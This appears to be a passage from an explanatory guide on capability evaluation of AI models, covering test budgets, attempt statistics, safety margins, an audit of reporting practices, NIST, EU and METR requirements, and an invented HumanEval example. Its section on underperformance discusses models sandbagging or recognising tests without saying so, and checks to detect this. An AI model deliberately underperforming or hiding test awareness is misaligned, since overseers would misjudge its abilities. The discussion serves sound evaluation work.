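The evaluation budget includes access to the model as well as tokens and money. Barnett and Thiergart note that testing for misuse may require giving evaluators more access than the public gets, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. Otherwise, evaluators could mistake a refusal for inability, and a malicious user might later find a way around the refusal.

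An agent with a large budget also may not use all of it. In *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, agents with larger budgets used more in total but a smaller share of what they had. An evaluator should therefore report how much each failed attempt used and why it stopped.

To show that a user is unlikely to succeed at a task, an evaluator needs to make more attempts than the user would. Suppose the user can make ten attempts and recognise a success, and the evaluator sees ten failures. A model with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can't confidently rule out that chance. But it would give the user at least one success about 95% of the time.

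To be 95% confident that the user's chance of any success is below 5%, the evaluator needs n failures in a row, where k is the number of attempts the user can make:

$$n = k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58k$$

For ten attempts, that is about 584 failures, assuming attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Few evaluators can run that many attempts on long tasks. They can learn more from each failure by recording how far the model got, since an agent that completes nine of ten steps is much closer to success than one that never starts.

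### Was the model underperforming on purpose?

Better prompts, tools and budgets reveal an ability only if the model uses them to do the task. If a model deliberately fails, which researchers call sandbagging, even an otherwise competent search could miss the ability. The developer may have trained the model to fail the tests, though METR expects active elicitation to make this form of cheating harder. A model might also underperform strategically without its developer telling it to.

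Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify assuming that they have drawn out enough of a model's ability to assess misuse, where the standard is what malicious people could achieve with it. To assess harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, evaluators have to get close to the true limit of its ability, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to justify claiming that they had.

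Signs that the model has recognised the test are relevant but inconclusive. The International Network recommends reporting any case in which a model's output mentions that it is being evaluated. However, a model can recognise a test and still perform at its full ability. It can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and evaluators don't yet have an established way to measure this.

An evaluator can also compare a model's results on related tasks. If the model writes complex network software but fails at simple security tasks that need the same skills, it may be refusing or holding back. This comparison would not detect a model that underperforms consistently across all related tasks.

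Evaluators can test the procedure on a model with a known hidden ability. If the procedure fails to reveal that ability, a negative result on another model is much less convincing. Success is encouraging but limited evidence, because a real model's ability might be hidden in a different way. This premise is usually the hardest of the four to support, so evaluators who claim that a model lacks an ability should list their checks and state that they assume no undetected underperformance.

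### How much could later methods add?

A safety margin is testable only if it has a number, a budget and a date. For example, an evaluator might state that a model now solves at most 10% of a set of tasks, and predict that no method available by December 2027 will raise this above 25% at a cost of $1,000 per task. Anyone can then test the prediction by trying the new methods on the same model.

There is little evidence to show how large the margin should be. METR (2024) gained only 8 points from its own work on GPT-4's harness but still expected substantial room for improvement. Eli and Joel warned in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* that their estimates contained a lot of guesswork. The margin is therefore mostly a judgment, and the evaluator should explain it and rerun the test when a major new method appears. There is good reason to choose a larger margin for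 a model whose weights are public, because nobody can withdraw the copies if the margin turns out to be too small.

### What published studies disclose

Most published studies don't provide enough detail to check premises like these. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other applied fields. Of 112,303 records from OpenAlex, an open index of research, they included 18,574 papers, nearly all from January 2022 to April 2026. They could retrieve the full text of 4,766. A language model selected the papers and extracted the details, and two people coded a sample to check its work.

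The table shows how many of the full texts reported each item, where it applied.

| Item | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that have the option | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting of the model and harness | 1.2% |

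Coding papers did slightly better than the others on the last item, at 2.4%, but only 5% of them gave an evaluation date, compared with 28% of medical papers. Across the whole sample, 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general instead of the model tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far each paper's best model was behind the best one available at the time. They used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points per year. (The abstract gives 10.85 and 5.53 for these two figures, but the detailed results give the lower ones.)

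The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. When a paper gave no evaluation date, the researchers assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. The median gap falls from 14.84 points with an assumed delay of 0 days to 3.83 points with a delay of 365 days. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may reflect unusually careful work, but the typical gap could well be much smaller than the headline figure.

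The audit estimates that 8.9% of the papers where a human comparison would be expected had all three problems: the model was at least 12 points behind, the elicitation was weak or poorly reported, and the abstract generalised to AI without a human comparison. The estimate rises to 36.8% if only one of the last two problems is required. Neither figure includes coding papers.

None of this directly measures an elicitation gap. The index compares models, and a paper that doesn't mention reasoning may still have used it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate, only as an illustration, that nine downgrades together would cut a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Six of the nine effects are interpolated from other results, the three measured ones also involve a change of model, and the calculation assumes that the effects are independent.

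Their summary of earlier work also overstates the result of METR's 2024 experiment, which they cite as evidence that differences between careful and naive elicitation "dwarf" those between successive model versions. METR described the gain from OpenAI's post-training as comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and METR's own work on the harness produced a smaller gain.

### What NIST, the EU and METR ask for

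Three documents set out what evaluators should do or disclose, and they differ in legal force. The US standards agency, NIST, released the first draft of its guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's guide still linked to that draft in July, and no final version appears to have come out since. The guidance is voluntary and would remain so if finalized.

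The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is also voluntary, but it helps developers comply with a binding law, the EU's AI Act. Developers can show compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement, which can include demands for information and model recalls, starts on August 2, 2026.

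METR's suggested report and attestation are part of its 2024 example guidelines and have no legal force.

| | NIST draft | EU code | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Voluntary draft | Voluntary route to compliance with binding law | Example guidelines |
| Intended for | Anyone who evaluates language models | Developers who sign the code | Evaluators of potentially dangerous abilities |
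| Elicitation | One design principle, alongside comparability, realism and cost | At least state-of-the-art methods, suited to likely misusers and expected use | The best available model version and harness, with spurious failures fixed |
| Evidence or disclosure | Settings, uncertainty, results for each problem and suitably qualified claims | Evidence that results are valid, apply outside the test and are reproducible | A reason for every failed run, any warning signs, and two declarations |

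The details of the NIST draft come from the Princeton comment. According to the comment, the draft treats publishing transcripts as an emerging practice and the number of trials as a setting that balances cost against uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement.

The EU code is the most explicit about deliberate underperformance. Its appendix on elicitation, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. Its examples of suitable measures include more computation, tools and fine-tuning. The "state of the art" changes over time, so a protocol that met that standard in 2025 may not meet it now.

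METR's two declarations are best suited to claims that a model cannot do something. Evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests that another team later try to beat the score, and that someone compare the predicted performance with what the model eventually achieves. These checks could show that the declarations were wrong, so evaluators have a reason to search seriously for improvements before they sign.

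The NIST draft is more useful for an ordinary benchmark score because readers can check the result for each problem without relying on the evaluator's judgment.

### Auditing one claim

Consider an invented claim: "Model X solves 73% of HumanEval." The table sets each part of the sentence against the evaluator's equally invented records.

| Words | What a reader can't tell | What the records show |
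|---|---|---|
| "Model X" | Version, provider, date and reasoning setting | The smallest of three versions, run by an outside provider in October 2026 with reasoning off |
| "solves" | Number of attempts and type of feedback | One attempt and up to four repair rounds, with error messages from the hidden tests |
| "73%" | Number of runs and of prompts tried | 120 problems in a single run, using the best of ten prompts on the same problems |
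| "of HumanEval" | Which problems and which tests | All 164 problems with the original tests, public since 2021 |

The records also show that the model solved 98 problems (60%) on the first attempt and that nine of its first replies failed because the extraction program couldn't find the code.

Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist that would catch some of these omissions. They propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the reasoning setting, or whether the result concerns the best available models or a particular tier. But none of the 13 headings covers the source of repair feedback or the problems used to choose the prompt. Those two omissions are the main reasons 73% is misleading in this example.

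The evaluator can correct the claim without new runs by writing, "In one run, with a prompt chosen on the same problems, the smallest version of model X solved 98 of 164 HumanEval problems on the first attempt and 120 within five attempts, using error messages from the hidden tests." The corrected claim is accurate, but the reader still can't tell how much luck, prompt selection or extra attempts contributed to the results.

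A more reliable claim needs a new experiment. The evaluator fixes the extraction program, chooses a prompt on MBPP and runs the test five times. Repair feedback now comes only from the examples in each problem's docstring, and the hidden tests check one final program. A control makes fresh attempts with the same token limit and uses the same examples to choose which program to submit. With invented results, the claim could then read:

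> In November 2026, the smallest version of model X (exact version and provider listed), with reasoning off, solved 64% of HumanEval's 164 problems on the first attempt. This is the average of five runs, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Repair with the public examples raised the average to 69%, and fresh attempts with the same token limit raised it to 68%, so the feedback had no clear benefit. The evaluator used MBPP to choose the prompt from ten candidates. For similar problems, the first-attempt score has a margin of error of about 7 points. The model may have trained on HumanEval, so its score on new problems could be lower. The prompts, code, replies and results for each problem are public.

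A developer who plans to use this version for short Python functions, without testing its answers, can use the 64% figure as a starting estimate. Comparing this version with model Y would require testing Y on the same problems with equal tuning effort. Model X may still be able to solve the remaining problems, because the evaluator tried only ten prompts and never turned reasoning on.
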